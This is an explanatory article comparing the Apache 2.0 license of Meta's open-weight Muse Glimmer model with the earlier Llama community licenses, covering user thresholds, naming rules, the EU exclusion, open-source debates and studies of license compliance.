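# The Apache 2.0 license of Meta's Muse Glimmer compared with the Llama licenses

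## What Meta released and what a model license governs

Muse Glimmer is an AI language model that Meta released on 10 August 2026. It has about 30 billion parameters, and anyone can download it for free. Davison (2026) reported in *Meta launches open AI model* that it can run on a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. For its earlier downloadable models, the Llama family, Meta wrote its own licenses, which limited who could use the models and for what. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the new license "clean" and "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

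### The August release

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Meta built Muse Glimmer for agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps and call on other software, for instance to search a mailbox or edit a file. Meta argues on its developer site that such an agent "needs deep access to your context". A model on the user's own machine can have that access without sending the user's files to a company's servers.

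Meta made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, a much larger model that was closed at the time, meaning outsiders could use it only through Meta's services. Meta used distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the team's technical report, describes the procedure. At every point in a text, a language model gives a score to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The team recorded Muse Spark's 256 highest scores at each point while Muse Spark was in training, and trained Muse Glimmer to match them. This was the only target for the first 95% of the initial training run. For the last 5%, the team switched to the actual next tokens to correct for the scores it had discarded. Muse Spark also supplied worked examples of agent tasks for the later stages, and token-by-token feedback on Muse Glimmer's attempts. According to Engadget's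 *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (2026), the larger model was Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta's model card and report give no version.

Muse Glimmer takes in text and images and produces text. In Meta's tests it beat Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model of similar size, at calling tools (75.5 to 62.5 on the MCP Atlas benchmark) but did worse at operating a desktop computer (65.9 to 75.6 on OSWorld-Verified). *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, points out that Muse Glimmer ranks slightly behind the Qwen model on an independent index that combines many benchmarks.

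In the model card, the data sheet that goes with the download, Meta lists what it released, all of it under Apache 2.0:

- The full-precision weights, for fine-tuning and research. The language model alone takes up 55.7 GB, more than a consumer graphics card can hold.
- Two compressed versions of the weights, with roughly 4 bits for each number instead of 16. One is 19.7 GB, for graphics cards with 32 GB of memory. The other is 16.8 GB, for cards with 24 GB. Meta measured an average loss of accuracy of 0.2% for the larger file and 1.0% for the smaller.
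- A drafter, which is a small companion model that proposes blocks of 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check. On an Nvidia RTX 5090 card it makes text come out about three times as fast.
- A perception encoder of about 1.8 billion parameters, which converts images into a form that the language model can process.

Meta also offers ready-made builds of Muse Glimmer for ExecuTorch, a program for running models on personal devices. The builds are on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

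### What a model consists of

A working model depends on its weights, the data and code used to train them, and the code needed to run them.

Meta has not published Muse Glimmer's training data. In one sentence of the model card, Meta states that the data came from public sources, third parties and its own products and services, and that outside vendors and Meta staff curated it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists the kinds of material (web documents, code, mathematics, text in many languages, and images), outlines the filtering and gives a cut-off date of 4 January 2026. These details are not enough to reconstruct the collection. Because Meta used distillation, the training material also included Muse Spark's recorded scores, which a developer would still lack even with every web page in the collection.

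Meta also withheld the training code, the programs that filter the data and adjust the weights, though the team describes much of the recipe, some of it in detail. For example, near the end of the initial training run, the team saved a copy of the weights every 200 steps, tried several ways of averaging the copies, and settled on a plain average of four. Another laboratory could imitate the recipe with its own data and its own large model as teacher, but it would end up with a different model.

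People can do a good deal with the weights alone. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) includes an example that fine-tunes the model on a small part of the MolmoWeb dataset, without Meta's data or training code. It estimates that a light form of fine-tuning, which leaves most of the weights unchanged, fits on a single data-center chip with 80 GB of memory, and that adjusting all the weights takes eight such chips. That is within reach of a small company or a university group, but training a model of this size from scratch mostly is not.

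To run Muse Glimmer from its weights, a program has to arrange the numbers into layers and do the arithmetic, and for that it needs a description of the model's architecture. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, has included this description since 10 August, and older versions cannot load the files. Hugging Face added support to its transformers library on the same date. These programs are separate works with their own authors and licenses, MIT for llama.cpp and Apache 2.0 for transformers, and Meta's choice of license for the weights does not affect them.

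The Apache license on Muse Glimmer covers the files Meta released for download, along with copies and modified versions of them. It does not grant rights to the training data or the training code. Different parts of a model can carry different licenses. With the first LLaMA, in 2023, Meta released the code for running the model under the GNU General Public License, an open-source license, and the weights under terms that allowed only noncommercial research.

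### What a license does

Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or pass on someone else's work without permission. A license is that permission in writing, usually with conditions, and a user who breaks the conditions can lose the permission and face a lawsuit. Copyright protection is less certain for a model's weights than for ordinary software. Copyright protects what a human author creates, but an automatic process produces the weights, and lawyers disagree about how much protection they have. This may be one reason companies that write their own model licenses tend to frame them as contracts too. A user accepts the Llama licenses, for instance, by clicking a button or by using the model.

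Once people download a model, the license is nearly the only control its maker keeps. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Meta cannot see how a copy of Muse Glimmer is used on a laptop, which may be offline, and has no technical means of taking the copy back.

Apache 2.0 is one of the best-known permissive licenses, which allow use, change and resale on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. For example, NVIDIA offers the model as a trial service under its own terms of service and its own model agreement, and says on its *Muse Glimmer* page that the base model is under Apache 2.0. A company needs no separate deal with Meta to do this.

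A custom license is one that the owner of a work writes for that work, with whatever conditions the owner likes. The Llama community licenses, which Meta wrote for Llama 2 to Llama 4, included an acceptable use policy (a binding list of forbidden uses) and a special rule for the largest companies. Baseten's *Meta AI* page, published by the hosting company, describes the Llama licenses as "version-specific", so a business that moved from one Llama version to the next had to check a new license. Apache 2.0, by contrast, has the same wording in every project, and many legal departments settled their view of it years ago.

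A model license does not restrict the model's owner. Muse Glimmer breaks text into tokens with the Llama 4 tokenizer, which Meta first distributed under the Llama 4 license. Another company that wanted to build on that tokenizer had to follow the Llama terms, but Meta could reuse it in a model with a different license. Meta could also train Muse Glimmer on the outputs of a closed model without asking anyone for permission.

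### Open-weight and open source

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its license lets them do with the weights and whatever else the maker withholds. Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer are both open-weight, but Llama 4 has a custom license with many conditions, while Muse Glimmer has a permissive one.

"Open source" is a more contested label than "open weight", and Meta has used both for Muse Glimmer. Its developer site calls the model "an open-weight model", while *Muse Glimmer 30B* calls it "an open-source 30B parameter causal language model". People who accept the open-source label point to the license. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, approved that license long ago. Others object that a model is open source only if people can also study and rebuild it. In *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse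 Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, the head of the British industry body OpenUK, called the license truly open source but the model not fully so, because the data and code are not available.

### From LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

Meta has changed its terms several times since the first LLaMA.

| Date | Model | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Noncommercial research only, on application |
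| July 2023 | Llama 2 | First community license, with commercial use inside limits |
| April to December 2024 | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | A new community license for each version |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Llama 4 community license |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed, no download |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License, a custom license |

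Under the research-only terms of 2023, Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, but about a week after the announcement someone posted them on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. With Llama 2, Meta opened the download to businesses, and it kept that policy, with changes in wording, for almost three years.

Muse Spark, Meta's first model in a year and the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs, was a closed release. DeepLearning.AI's article *Life After Llama* treats it as a turn away from the whole open-weights strategy. Four months later, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. On the day of that release, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay in favor of American open-source AI. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and presented open models as the way to challenge Chinese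 developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, more than 27 times as many as Muse Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a custom license "with limited commercial terms" for the larger model instead of Apache 2.0. The custom license lets many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

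## What the Llama licenses allowed and forbade

The six Llama community licenses, from Llama 2 to Llama 4, share most of their wording. Meta grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the model, for business as well as research. Developers who modify a model own their modifications, although Meta keeps its rights in the original. In return, licensees accept conditions, several of which changed between versions.

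| Version and release date | Month that decides the user threshold | Using outputs to improve other language models | Required start of a derived model's name | Required credit on products | Licensees based in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 18 July 2023 | June 2023 | Forbidden | None | None | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | March 2024 | Forbidden | "Llama 3" | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | Same rights as others |
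| Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 | June 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | Same rights as others |
| Llama 3.2, 25 September 2024 | August 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | No rights to multimodal models |
| Llama 3.3, 6 December 2024 | November 2024 | Allowed | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | No rights to multimodal models |
| Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | March 2025 | Allowed | "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | No rights to multimodal models |

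The user threshold, the binding acceptable use policy and the rules on termination were in the first license and stayed in every later one.

### The threshold of 700 million users

The largest companies could not use Llama on the standard terms. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company had to request a separate license if its products and services, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users. Meta could refuse the request at its "sole discretion". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the count included monthly customers of software and hardware as well as users of online services, so a phone maker could also exceed the limit.

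Meta applies this test once for each version, based on the number of users in the calendar month before that version's release date. The later licenses repeat the clause with their own dates. Fortune (2023) reported this correctly for Llama 2, for which the deciding month was June 2023. Other press accounts leave the date out. TechTarget, for instance, gives the limit for Llama 4 as 700 million monthly users and adds that a business needs a commercial license "after that point", which wrongly suggests that a company could lose its rights by growing past the limit later.

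Under this clause, a company with 400 million users in March 2025 could adopt Llama 4, grow to a billion users and keep using it without asking Meta. It would need permission only for a later version. A start-up founded after a version's release could never reach the threshold for that version. But a company that was above the threshold in March 2025 and then lost half its users would still have to ask to use Llama 4. For each version, the clause therefore applied only to a short, fixed list of companies that were already among the largest in the world. Fortune described it as a move to lock out rivals, and discussed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a company with its own AI ambitions.

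The one exception to the threshold is for anyone who receives Llama as part of a finished product for end users. Employees of a company above the threshold could therefore use another firm's writing assistant built on Llama, but the company could not use the weights to build its own.

### Outputs, names and credit

Meta's licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade licensees to use the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama itself and models derived from it. This ruled out distilling Llama into a competing model. It also ruled out a more common practice, in which a developer has a large model write a few thousand sample answers and fine-tunes another company's small model on them.

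Meta states in its FAQ that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restricted the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", but the relevant clause mentions only large language models. A developer who used Llama 2 to label photo captions and then trained an image classifier on the labels would be in breach on Meta's reading, but not under the clause's wording.

Meta dropped the ban in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was an obvious candidate for training smaller models. Willison welcomed the change and noted that researchers had mostly ignored the ban anyway.

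A naming requirement took its place. Llama 3's license already required anyone who used the model to build and distribute another one to start the new model's name with "Llama 3". *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison by the lawyer Kyle Mitchell, shows that Meta shortened the prefix to "Llama" and extended the requirement to models trained on Llama's outputs. Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer who generates a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1 405B and trains a new model on it. The developer has to call the new model "Llama Xxxx" on release, even though it may contain none of Llama's weights.

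The license sets no minimum amount of Llama output before the naming rule applies. This gave companies with their own brands a reason to keep Llama's outputs out of their training data even after Meta lifted the ban. The rule does not apply to models that a company keeps to itself. Developers may use the name "Llama" only to comply with the rule, and they must follow Meta's brand guidelines when doing so. Any goodwill attached to the name belongs to Meta.

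From Llama 3 on, a business that offered a product with Llama in it also had to display "Built with Llama" (at first, "Built with Meta Llama 3") prominently on a website, in the interface, in a blog post or in the documentation. The Llama 3 license required this for any product that "uses" the model. In Llama 3.1 Meta changed the verb to "contains", which Mitchell read as tightening the language about when the duty applies. Under Meta's FAQ, a mention in the first few sentences of an "about" page is prominent enough, but a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not. A developer who only trained a separate model on Llama's outputs must follow the naming rule but need not display "Built with Llama".

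Since Llama 2, anyone who passes on the model has also had to include a copy of the license and keep a short copyright notice in a text file alongside it. Permissive licenses require a similar notice, but including the Llama license also passes on all its other conditions to the next recipient.

### The acceptable use policy and the exclusion of Europeans

Each license's acceptable use policy forbids uses ranging from malware to military work. The license links to the policy on the web instead of reprinting it, and the policy gives the same address for "the most recent copy". The address for Llama 2 did not include a version number. It is therefore unclear whether Meta could add a forbidden use and hold existing users to it. In its FAQ, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others with a prohibited or doubtful use to write in, and promises to consider requests case by case.

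The policy also contains Meta's exclusion of Europeans. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants "worldwide" rights without mentioning the European Union, but the accompanying policy withholds those rights from Europeans for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. In Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the exclusion covers individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but not end users of products that contain such a model.

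Meta's FAQ works through several cases:

- A company based outside the EU can build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it to customers in the EU.
- The same company can have developers in its EU office work on the model.
- If it has an affiliate based in the EU, the affiliate cannot take part in development or distribution.
- An EU resident who works for a company outside the EU can use the model for that job, but not for a personal project.

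The effect of this exclusion depended on the version. Llama 3.2 included text-only models, which Europeans could use like anyone else. Llama 3.3's policy contained the exclusion, but it had no effect because the 70-billion-parameter model could not process images. The exclusion covered every Llama 4 model. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the download page for one of the two models in that release, describes the whole collection as "natively multimodal". A French start-up that had built its product on Llama 3.1 therefore had no license to move to Llama 4, while an American competitor could move and sell the resulting product in France. Neither the policy nor the FAQ gives a reason for the exclusion.

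### Getting the model and losing it

Users had to accept the license before Meta let them download the weights. On Hugging Face, the Llama 2 page required visitors to log in and share their contact information with Meta. By Llama 4, users had to give their full legal name, their date of birth and the full name of their organization "with all corporate identifiers" on a form. They could not correct the form after sending it, and a mistake could prevent them from accessing the model and others on the site. Approval was not always quick. On the discussion board for Llama 4 Scout, one user opened a thread titled "Gated Repo Permission Still Pending for Llama-4", and students posted their own requests.

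The form gave Meta a record that a named person had agreed to the terms, which is useful if Meta has to rely on contract instead of copyright. The record was incomplete because the license lets recipients redistribute the model, so copies could reach people who had not filled in the form. For them, Meta relied on the rule that using the model counts as acceptance. A court would probably find it easier to hold someone to terms they had clicked on.

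A user could lose the license in two ways. If the user broke any condition, Meta could terminate the license, and the user then had to delete the model and stop using it. The license gave no grace period to fix the breach. The license also ended automatically on the day a user sued Meta, or anyone else, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringed the user's intellectual property, including copyrights and patents. For example, a publisher that used Llama in its office would have lost its license if it sued Meta because the model reproduced passages from its books.

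Licensees also promised to cover Meta's costs if a third party brought a claim over their use of Llama. California law governs the agreement, and disputes must go to California's courts.

### Why critics said Llama was not open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source from the day of its release. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected the same month in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, finding that the license failed two of the ten criteria in its Open Source Definition. The license failed point 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, because the user threshold restricts commercial use for some companies. It failed point 6, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor, because the acceptable use policy rules out whole fields.

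The OSI defends point 6 by arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. Its example is the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy ruled out uses connected with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, and some of those uses could be highly beneficial. The OSI considers even a requirement to obey the law a problem, because laws differ between places and some are unjust. It did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back its competitors, but it objected to Meta using the term "open source" while doing so and asked Meta to correct the statement.

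Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source* quotes Karen Sandler, the head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects. In her view, the user threshold alone made the license "non-free and not open source". Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk said, "Imagine if Linux was open source unless you worked at Facebook."

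In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation published its own evaluation of the Llama 3.1 license. The foundation judges licenses by four freedoms. The first, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose, so a license that forbids certain uses can't satisfy it. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes the foundation's conclusion: "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". Its deeper objection was that the license gave a company powers that only elected governments should exercise, through legislation. It also criticized Meta for using a license that didn't address the particular problems machine learning raises for software freedom.

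The foundation was judging whether Llama is "free software", a label that Meta had not claimed. A few weeks later, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* connected that question to whether Llama is open source. It endorsed the foundation's evaluation and said the Llama 3 licenses failed freedom 0 and points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition. It added that there was no need to apply the initiative's new Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, because Llama already failed the older definition.

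The OSI also criticized the European exclusion as an example of Meta's restrictions getting worse with newer versions. The exclusion applies only to multimodal models and does not apply to end users, so the OSI overstated it in saying that Meta had excluded "any persons in the European Union from using the model". The license still discriminates between groups of people, though, because it gives an Irish developer fewer rights than a Canadian one.

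### Meta's defense of the term

Zuckerberg made the fullest case for open source AI in a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The letter compared Llama with Linux, which started behind the closed versions of Unix and overtook them as outside developers improved it. Zuckerberg argued that a company that has the weights can fine-tune the model on its own data, keep that data in-house and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the price or the rules. Openness also suited Meta, which does not make its money by selling access to models. Zuckerberg did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's platform, as it had on Apple's for its mobile apps.

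These are good reasons to release weights, and they apply to Llama despite the restrictions. A hospital that runs Llama 3.1 on its own servers gets the privacy and independence that Zuckerberg described. But in the letter he argues for openness in general and does not explain why a license with a user threshold and a list of forbidden uses should count as open source.

In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion of the letter on the OSI's forum, a participant suggested that Zuckerberg might think the OSI's definition applies to source code but not to language models. The participant saw some basis for this view because in some countries copyright does not protect the results of AI training, and it is unclear what legal force an ordinary open-source license has over weights there.

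When the OSI published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) reported that Llama did not meet it and that a clash with Meta was likely. Meta responded with a similar argument, that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions of open source do not capture the complexity of current models.

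The point has some merit for training data, which older software standards did not have to address. It does little to answer the 2023 objection, because anyone can see by reading the Llama licenses that they exclude certain people and certain uses, and it makes no difference whether the licensed files contain code or weights.

Meta used the term "open source" more carefully in its legal and technical documents than in its marketing. In its FAQ, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" without saying yes or no. It says it offers the models under "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. The download page for Llama 4 likewise describes "a custom commercial license". Protection against misuse is a reason to have an acceptable use policy, but it does not explain the user threshold, because having 700 million customers does not make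 a company more likely to misuse a model.

### Whether developers followed the terms

Several groups of researchers have studied what happens to a model's license when other people build on the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, call the gradual loss of the license's terms "license drift". They collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face, up to April 2025. They then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that mention them. Since a file may mention a model only in a comment, they parsed the code and kept only the projects that load or run a model. This left 136,375 projects and 6,999 models. They used a scanner to identify the licenses in each project and a table of rules to determine whether those licenses were compatible with the model's.

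The study groups Llama's licenses with others written specially for machine-learning models and gives no separate figure for Llama. Such licenses covered 19% of the models with a recorded license, but only 0.4% of the projects that used one of these models had a license of the same kind. Most of the other projects had a permissive license. Jewitt and colleagues counted a violation in 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of the violations, a project under a permissive license used a model under a machine-learning license.

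That result depends heavily on the table of rules. When the team applied the European Commission's table, which was designed for ordinary software and has no rules for machine-learning licenses, the violation rate dropped to 3.2%. Most of the violations under the team's own table follow one pattern, in which a project under a permissive license uses a model such as Llama. Without that pattern, the team's rate would be about 5%, so the result depends mostly on whether such use breaks the rules.

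A project that uses a Llama model without mentioning Meta's license often does not breach it. Only people who distribute the model or a product that contains it have to pass on the license. Many GitHub projects contain only code, which downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it, and that person has to get through Meta's form first. The programmer can license the code under Apache 2.0. Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code can have a different license, provided that the model's terms come with it. Their figure is good evidence that developers rarely mention a model's terms, but much weaker evidence that a third of them are in breach.

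*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced 12,180 GitHub projects back through 3,988 models to the datasets behind them, and found at least one license conflict in 52% of these chains. One common conflict was an Apache 2.0 project that depended on something under the Llama 2 license. The definition of a conflict is again broad. It includes cases where one party declared no license, as well as combinations of the MIT license and Apache 2.0, which most open-source lawyers regard as compatible.

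A smaller test in the same study is more convincing because it relied on developers' own responses. Wang and colleagues reported 60 of the conflicts to the projects concerned. By the time the paper was written, developers had confirmed 11 and fixed 8. Six of the confirmed cases involved licenses specific to AI, such as Llama 2's. The study also suggests that many people did not understand the terms, since questions about what a license means made up 21.1% of the license discussions on model pages, against 3.6% on the pages of software projects.

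Fine-tuned models are a clearer case than code, because a fine-tuned Llama contains Llama's weights and whoever distributes it has to pass on Meta's license. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that licenses tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licenses require derived works to keep the same terms). They call this counterintuitive, and legally it is, since someone who fine-tunes a model normally has no power to loosen its terms. The trend covers all restrictive licenses, so it does not show how often people relabeled Llama models.

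None of this research can test the conditions aimed at large businesses. Companies that needed Meta's permission, or that were not allowed to use Llama 4 because they were based in the EU, would mostly use the model inside their own systems, where a search of GitHub would not find it.

Developers also neglect the terms of permissive licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of the permissively licensed models it covers fully met their licenses' few requirements. Much of the disregard for Llama's terms may therefore have been habit rather than a reaction to Meta's conditions.

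## What Apache 2.0 changes, clause by clause

Apache 2.0 has nine sections, which grant rights, put a few duties on people who pass the model on, and protect Meta from liability. None of them limits who can use Muse Glimmer or for what purpose. The license has no user threshold, acceptable use policy, European exclusion or naming rule.

### The copyright and patent grants

Section 2 of the *Apache License 2.0* (2004), as published in SPDX's catalog of software licenses, allows everyone who receives the work to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute it. The permission is worldwide, free of charge, perpetual and irrevocable. Meta could take Muse Glimmer off Hugging Face and release its successor on other terms, but people who already have the model could keep using it and give copies to others, who would get the same rights.

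Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a "limited" and "non-transferable" license, which Meta can end if the user breaks any condition. If a company buys a start-up's assets, including a product built on Llama 4, the start-up cannot transfer its license, so the buyer has to accept the terms itself. A buyer that was above the user threshold when Llama 4 came out has to ask Meta for a license. The buyer of a product built on Muse Glimmer does not need Meta's consent.

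Permission to copy a work does not include permission to use patented inventions in it, so Section 3 of Apache 2.0 adds a patent license. It covers only patents that Meta can license and that people necessarily infringe by using what Meta contributed. For instance, if Meta had a patent on the way Muse Glimmer's drafter works, anyone could still use the drafter. But if a developer connected Muse Glimmer to an advertising system that infringed a different Meta patent, the license would not protect the advertising system. The license does not cover other companies' patents.

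The patent section is harder to apply to weights than to software. A program can carry out a patented method by itself, but weights need separate software such as llama.cpp to run them. A lawyer for Meta could argue that the weights alone infringe nothing, so the patent license does not extend to running them. The argument would probably fail, since the main use of weights is running the model. It would be harder to make under the Llama 4 license, which covers any "intellectual property or other rights" that Meta owns in the materials and includes "trained model weights" in its definition of the model.

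### Passing the model on

Apache 2.0 places no duties on people who only run Muse Glimmer themselves. Under section 4, duties begin when someone distributes a copy, modified or not:

- The distributor must include a copy of the license.
- Any modified files must carry a prominent notice that the distributor changed them.
- The distributor must keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the source form of the work.
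- If the work came with a text file called NOTICE, the distributor must reproduce its attributions in a notice file, in the documentation or on screen.

The second condition requires only a statement that a file has changed, with no account of how, even if fine-tuning changes nearly all of Muse Glimmer's 30 billion parameters. Programmers usually add this statement as a line at the top of a source file. Fine-tuning produces a file of numbers that nobody reads, but the files that llama.cpp uses have descriptive fields, so a developer can put the statement there and repeat it in the model card.

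The audit in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, as cited in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, found that 95.8% of the models labeled permissive on Hugging Face lacked the license text. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* argues that a label on a platform is not a license grant, and that users who rely on one risk a claim from the owner. This warning is fair for copies uploaded by strangers but too strong for Meta's own pages. The appendix to Apache 2.0 recommends applying the license with a short notice and a link. Meta also states in the model card that all the released files are under Apache 2.0, and a court would be unlikely to let it go back on that statement.

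### Names, warranties and liability

Section 6 grants no right to use Meta's trademarks, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. A company can say that its product is based on Muse Glimmer, but the license does not entitle it to call the product "Muse Glimmer Pro".

Under sections 7 and 8, Meta provides the model "as is", without promising that it works or that using it won't infringe anyone's rights. Meta accepts no liability for damages unless the law imposes it, as the law may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

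For a business, the lack of any promise about infringement may be the most costly of these terms. Many companies that sell access to closed models offer indemnification, meaning they pay if someone sues a customer over the model's output. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content* that these promises usually depend on the customer using the provider's content filters, and that open-weight licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 "typically disclaim everything". If Muse Glimmer reproduced a page of a novel in a company's brochure and the novelist sued, the company would have to pay for its own defense.

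Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, recommends that companies have people review a model's outputs before relying on them. It adds that firms hosting open-weight models for others may offer some contractual protection. Section 9 of Apache 2.0 allows for this by letting a distributor charge for a warranty or indemnity, provided that it acts only in its own name and covers any costs the promise causes Meta.

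Llama 4 users get no warranty either. Their license rules out claims for lost profits and indirect losses but not for direct damages, while Apache 2.0 rules out all three. In theory, a Llama user could therefore claim slightly more from Meta than a Muse Glimmer user could. But Llama users also have to cover Meta's costs when a third party brings a claim over their use of Llama, and Apache 2.0 has no such rule for ordinary users.

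### The two licenses side by side

| Subject | Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) | Llama 4 license |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone | Anyone except companies with over 700 million monthly users at release, and people and companies based in the EU |
| Forbidden uses | None | Those in the acceptable use policy |
| Duration | Perpetual and irrevocable | Until terminated, which Meta can do for any breach |
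| Patents | A separate license for patents that the work necessarily infringes | Part of a general license of Meta's rights |
| Training other models on the outputs | No conditions | Allowed, but a released model's name must start with "Llama" |
| Distributing copies | License text, notice of changes, existing notices | License text, copyright notice, "Built with Llama" |
| Offering the model as an online service | No duties | License text, "Built with Llama" |
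| Meta's trademarks | Only to describe the model's origin | "Llama", where the naming rule requires it |
| Suing over the model | A patent suit ends the patent license | Any infringement suit ends the whole license |
| Warranty | None | None |
| Covering Meta's costs | Only for distributors who offer their own warranty | For any third-party claim over the licensee's use |
| Law and courts | Not specified | California |
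| Acceptance | No provision | By clicking or by using the model |

### Five companies under each license

A company that had 800 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs a separate license from Meta to use that model. If it had as many users when Muse Glimmer came out, it could download that model and build on it the same day, on the same terms as anyone else and without telling Meta.

A German start-up wants to build an app that reads photographed invoices. The European exclusion in Meta's policy bars it from building on Llama 4. The exclusion depends on what the model can do, so the start-up would have no rights to use Llama 4 even if its app handled only text. It can build the app on Muse Glimmer and use the model's image input, because Apache 2.0 has no regional exception. The start-up still has to comply with European law on privacy and AI.

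An AI laboratory could have Muse Glimmer write a million solutions to programming problems and train a rival model on them. Apache 2.0 has no rule about outputs, and Meta's model card lists generating training data for other models among the intended uses. The laboratory could give its model any name and would not have to mention Muse Glimmer. The Llama 4 license also allows this kind of training, but its naming rule would apply if the laboratory released the resulting model.

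A software company could fine-tune Muse Glimmer on legal contracts and sell the result under its own name. Section 4 of Apache 2.0 lets it set different terms for its modifications and for the modified model as a whole. It can charge for each copy, forbid customers to redistribute it and keep its fine-tuning data secret. It must include the Apache license and the notices, so a customer who reads them can learn that the product is built on someone else's work and get the original from Meta for free. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, it isn't distributing the model, so these duties don't apply.

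The same company could sell a fine-tuned Llama 4, but Meta's rules on naming, credit and passing on the license would prevent it from doing so purely under its own name and terms. The duties to give credit and include the license would still apply if the company sold access over the internet, because they also cover a "product or service" that contains the model.

Renamed copies of Muse Glimmer already exist. On Hugging Face, a user called arpecious offers one as Optime-30B, still labeled Apache 2.0. The license allows the new name. If the uploader changed the weights, the files should carry a notice saying so, but the model card is copied from Muse Glimmer's and still lists Meta as the author. Cooley advises companies to trace the origin and licensing history of any weights that someone else has modified or passed on.

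Finally, suppose a chip maker sues Meta over patents. If the suit is about Meta's headsets, it affects neither license, because both clauses apply only to claims about the model. If the chip maker claims that Muse Glimmer infringes its patents, its patent license for Muse Glimmer ends on the day it files the suit, even if it sues another user of the model instead of Meta. Apache 2.0 treats all companies under common control as one licensee, so a suit by one subsidiary ends the patent license for the whole group.

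The chip maker keeps its copyright license, however, and can continue to use Muse Glimmer unless that infringes one of Meta's patents. A similar suit over Llama 4 would end all of its rights to that model, as would a copyright suit. Under Apache 2.0, a copyright suit would not affect its rights.

### NVIDIA's added terms

People who get Muse Glimmer from a company other than Meta may have to accept more conditions, as the users of NVIDIA's trial service do. In the *NVIDIA Open Model Agreement*, which governs the use of the model there, NVIDIA (2026) repeats much of Apache 2.0 word for word, including the perpetual and irrevocable grant. It has no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses, and NVIDIA claims no ownership of outputs. But several of the additions resemble terms in the Llama licenses:

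- Anyone who uses the work accepts the agreement by doing so.
- A user who files a patent or copyright suit claiming that the work or its output infringes loses every license under the agreement for that work.
- Users cover NVIDIA's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the work or its output.
- Delaware law applies, and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California.
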